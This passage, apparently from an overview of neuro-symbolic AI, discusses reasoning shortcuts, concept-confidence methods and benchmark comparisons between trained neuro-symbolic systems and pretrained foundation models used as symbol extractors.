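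BEARS requires training five to ten networks instead of one. Neither method repairs a concept. A user learns that "red light" is unreliable, but someone still has to provide information that separates it from "pedestrian". Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues used the confidence estimates to choose which concepts a person should label next, which reduced the number of labels needed.

### Symbols from pretrained models

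Large pretrained models already recognise many concepts, so a designer can use one to name what is in an image and pass its output to a program. The program's rules then play no part in training, so they cannot cause the model to learn wrong symbols. Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, compared this approach with networks trained through a program.

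The trained systems were more accurate on three tasks, by 11 percentage points for adding five digits, 25 for handwritten formulas and 31 for identifying plants from their leaves. The pretrained models were more accurate by 39 points at working out family relationships from a text and by 15 at answering CLEVR's questions about pictures. Slight noise in the images also reduced the pretrained models' accuracy less, for example by 6 points on the formulas, compared with 21 for the trained systems.

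Stein and colleagues then checked whether the trained system's symbols were right in cases where only that system had the right answer. The symbols were right in none of the family cases, 14% of the CLEVR cases and 16% of the leaf cases. These cases were hard for the pretrained models, so the figures do not describe the trained systems' symbols in general. But they suggest that much of the trained systems' advantage in such cases did not come from more accurate perception.

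The leaf program identifies a species from the edge, shape and texture of its leaves, but photographs often do not show these features clearly. Most people who viewed the photographs disagreed with the trained system about the edge (59%) and the shape (60%). On texture, they hardly agreed with one another. In these cases, the program could reach the right species only from a wrong description. This is worse than an ordinary reasoning shortcut, because the correct symbols would have given the wrong answer. Better perception cannot fix this, so someone has to change the program.

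Current models would probably do better than the best pretrained models in the study, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which are now well behind the leading ones, because results improved with model size. But Marra and colleagues caution that a system built this way can inherit wrong meanings from the pretrained model. The overview cites studies from 2025 in which such models failed to recognise some basic visual concepts.

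The CLIP classifier in the benchmark scored 0.99 for answers about shapes but only 0.32 for concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues had to recover those concepts with a separate method after training, so some of the errors may come from that method. Using a pretrained model also replaces a small opaque recogniser with a far larger one, so anyone asking why it reported a red light has much more to examine.
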